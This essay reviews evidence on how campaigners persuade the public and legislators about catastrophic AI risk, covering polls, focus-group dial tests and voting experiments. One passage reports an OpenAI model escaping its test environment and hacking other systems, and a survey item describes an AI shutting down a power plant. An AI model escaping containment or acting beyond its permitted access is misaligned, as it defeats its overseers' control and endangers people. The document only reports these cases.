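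The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. Soares also had an interest in the result as both speaker and co-author. The event shows that some newcomers will raise their estimates after an hour of argument, but it did not test how many people could be persuaded to listen for that long.

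### Who gives the warning

Campaigners often quote the heads of AI companies, assuming that a warning is more convincing from someone with a financial reason to keep quiet. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, gives some evidence that this works on only part of the public. The firm played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing.

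The first-round script, in late July 2026, tried to make catastrophic AI risk plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round in August, full details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident.

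Engagious reports that the new account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Some compared it to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The resemblance didn't stop people from taking the account seriously, perhaps because the event was real, although Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make a serious warning sound like a Hollywood plot.

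Engagious gives no figures, and small groups can't represent the country. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole result. The result is still consistent with the idea of a focusing event, and it suggests that an incident can go largely unnoticed until someone explains it.

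The groups also heard a script in favour of rapid AI development, but it didn't persuade them, mainly because they disbelieved its promises about health, food and the economy. The argument about China did better with some conservative men, who feared that the United States would restrain itself while nothing restrained China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, even though Republicans in the America's New Majority Project survey overwhelmingly doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would keep one.

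Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Among voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with a call by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, for cutting red tape to help American companies win. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment". The Pope's statement is easier to agree with, since it requires nothing of voters and mentions no drawbacks.

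The largest group, 44%, neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks. The competitiveness argument may therefore depend heavily on who makes it and how, but the survey can't test this because it didn't identify the speakers. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws.

### Whether to lead with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should build a movement around jobs, children and relationships, and then use it to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. They argue that legislators won't stand up to a well-organised industry over an issue that few voters care about, and that warnings of extinction haven't made voters care. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which a government could also use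 against larger dangers.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar case based on what people have done. PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But only the petition had a specific target that local people could defeat.

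The essay's main example of a narrow harm leading to a broad law is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had recommended to her. The law that followed imposed duties on online platforms generally, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. It survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, which the essay attributes to cross-party support for child safety. However, the law still deals with harm from online content, and moving from there to rules about losing control of AI would be a much bigger step.

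Opponents of this strategy fear that it will win the wrong rules. A limit on data centres can protect a town's water supply without affecting how any company tests its models. Campaigns about children have already led California to regulate companion chatbots, but an age limit on such chatbots would do nothing about a system that could break into a power station. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could stall at measures like these, which might calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. They also warn that the industry could portray a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic.

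Recent American laws give each side some support. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without a mass movement behind them, though public pressure might have saved the outside evaluations that California and New York dropped. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is the strongest evidence that concern about present harms can help with catastrophic ones. Opponents who wanted to protect children or musicians also protected states' power to regulate AI, which California used less than three months later to enact SB 53.

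Politicians and the public may respond to different messages. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. This is the best available evidence on how legislators respond to such warnings, but it comes from a campaign and has no comparison group. Signing a public statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a bill, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled.

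The Engagious tests raise doubts about whether discussing present harms leads naturally to catastrophic AI risk. Both scripts were meant to start with familiar worries, such as jobs and data centres, and use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risk. In the first round, many people still found the catastrophic part implausible. It became believable only when the script included a real incident.

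But people may not need to believe in a catastrophe to support rules against one. In the first round, participants supported government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a kill switch whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risk. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. Toscano and Stone asked voters which harms should bring major fines or penalties for AI companies. About 70% supported them for a chatbot that convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, the same share for AI that gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% for an AI system that went rogue and shut down a power plant.

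These answers suggest that campaigners can talk about large-scale harms without losing their audience, as long as the harm is specific. A power plant is as concrete as a job, so describing what a dangerous system might do to one could avoid part of the dispute, although a power cut is a much smaller harm than human extinction.

### Whether the change lasts

Campaigners need people to still care about AI when an election or legislative vote comes. Hoes and Gilardi, Roniger, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions around the time people received the message, so their results can't show whether anyone held the new view a month later. Voters hear many other messages in a month, some of them from opponents of AI rules.

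Surveys suggest that more Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction, which may be a lasting effect of years of warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of the danger, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. Otto, who reported the results for the group, says that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With about 300 people in each survey, chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%.

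Warnings may have caused some of this increase, but people have also seen AI improve quickly and heard about it constantly in the news. Otto calls the method rough and thinks a majority in favour of rules specifically on extinction is still unlikely. Other evidence on the trend conflicts. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation research for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, wrote in 2025 that such concern was holding steady at around 60%.

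Even a lasting change in belief may not make the issue more salient. Most of the Harvard audience agreed strongly that AI risk should be a global priority, but nobody asked them to rank it against the cost of living. Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring how people would vote. They told each respondent that a Democratic or a Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI, chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting legal liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, including Republican candidates among Trump voters.

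Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote, and respondents had no other information about the candidates to weigh against their positions on AI. None of the three positions concerned catastrophic AI risk. The experiment therefore supports the view that child safety can win votes, but it did not test whether campaigning on preventing an AI catastrophe would.
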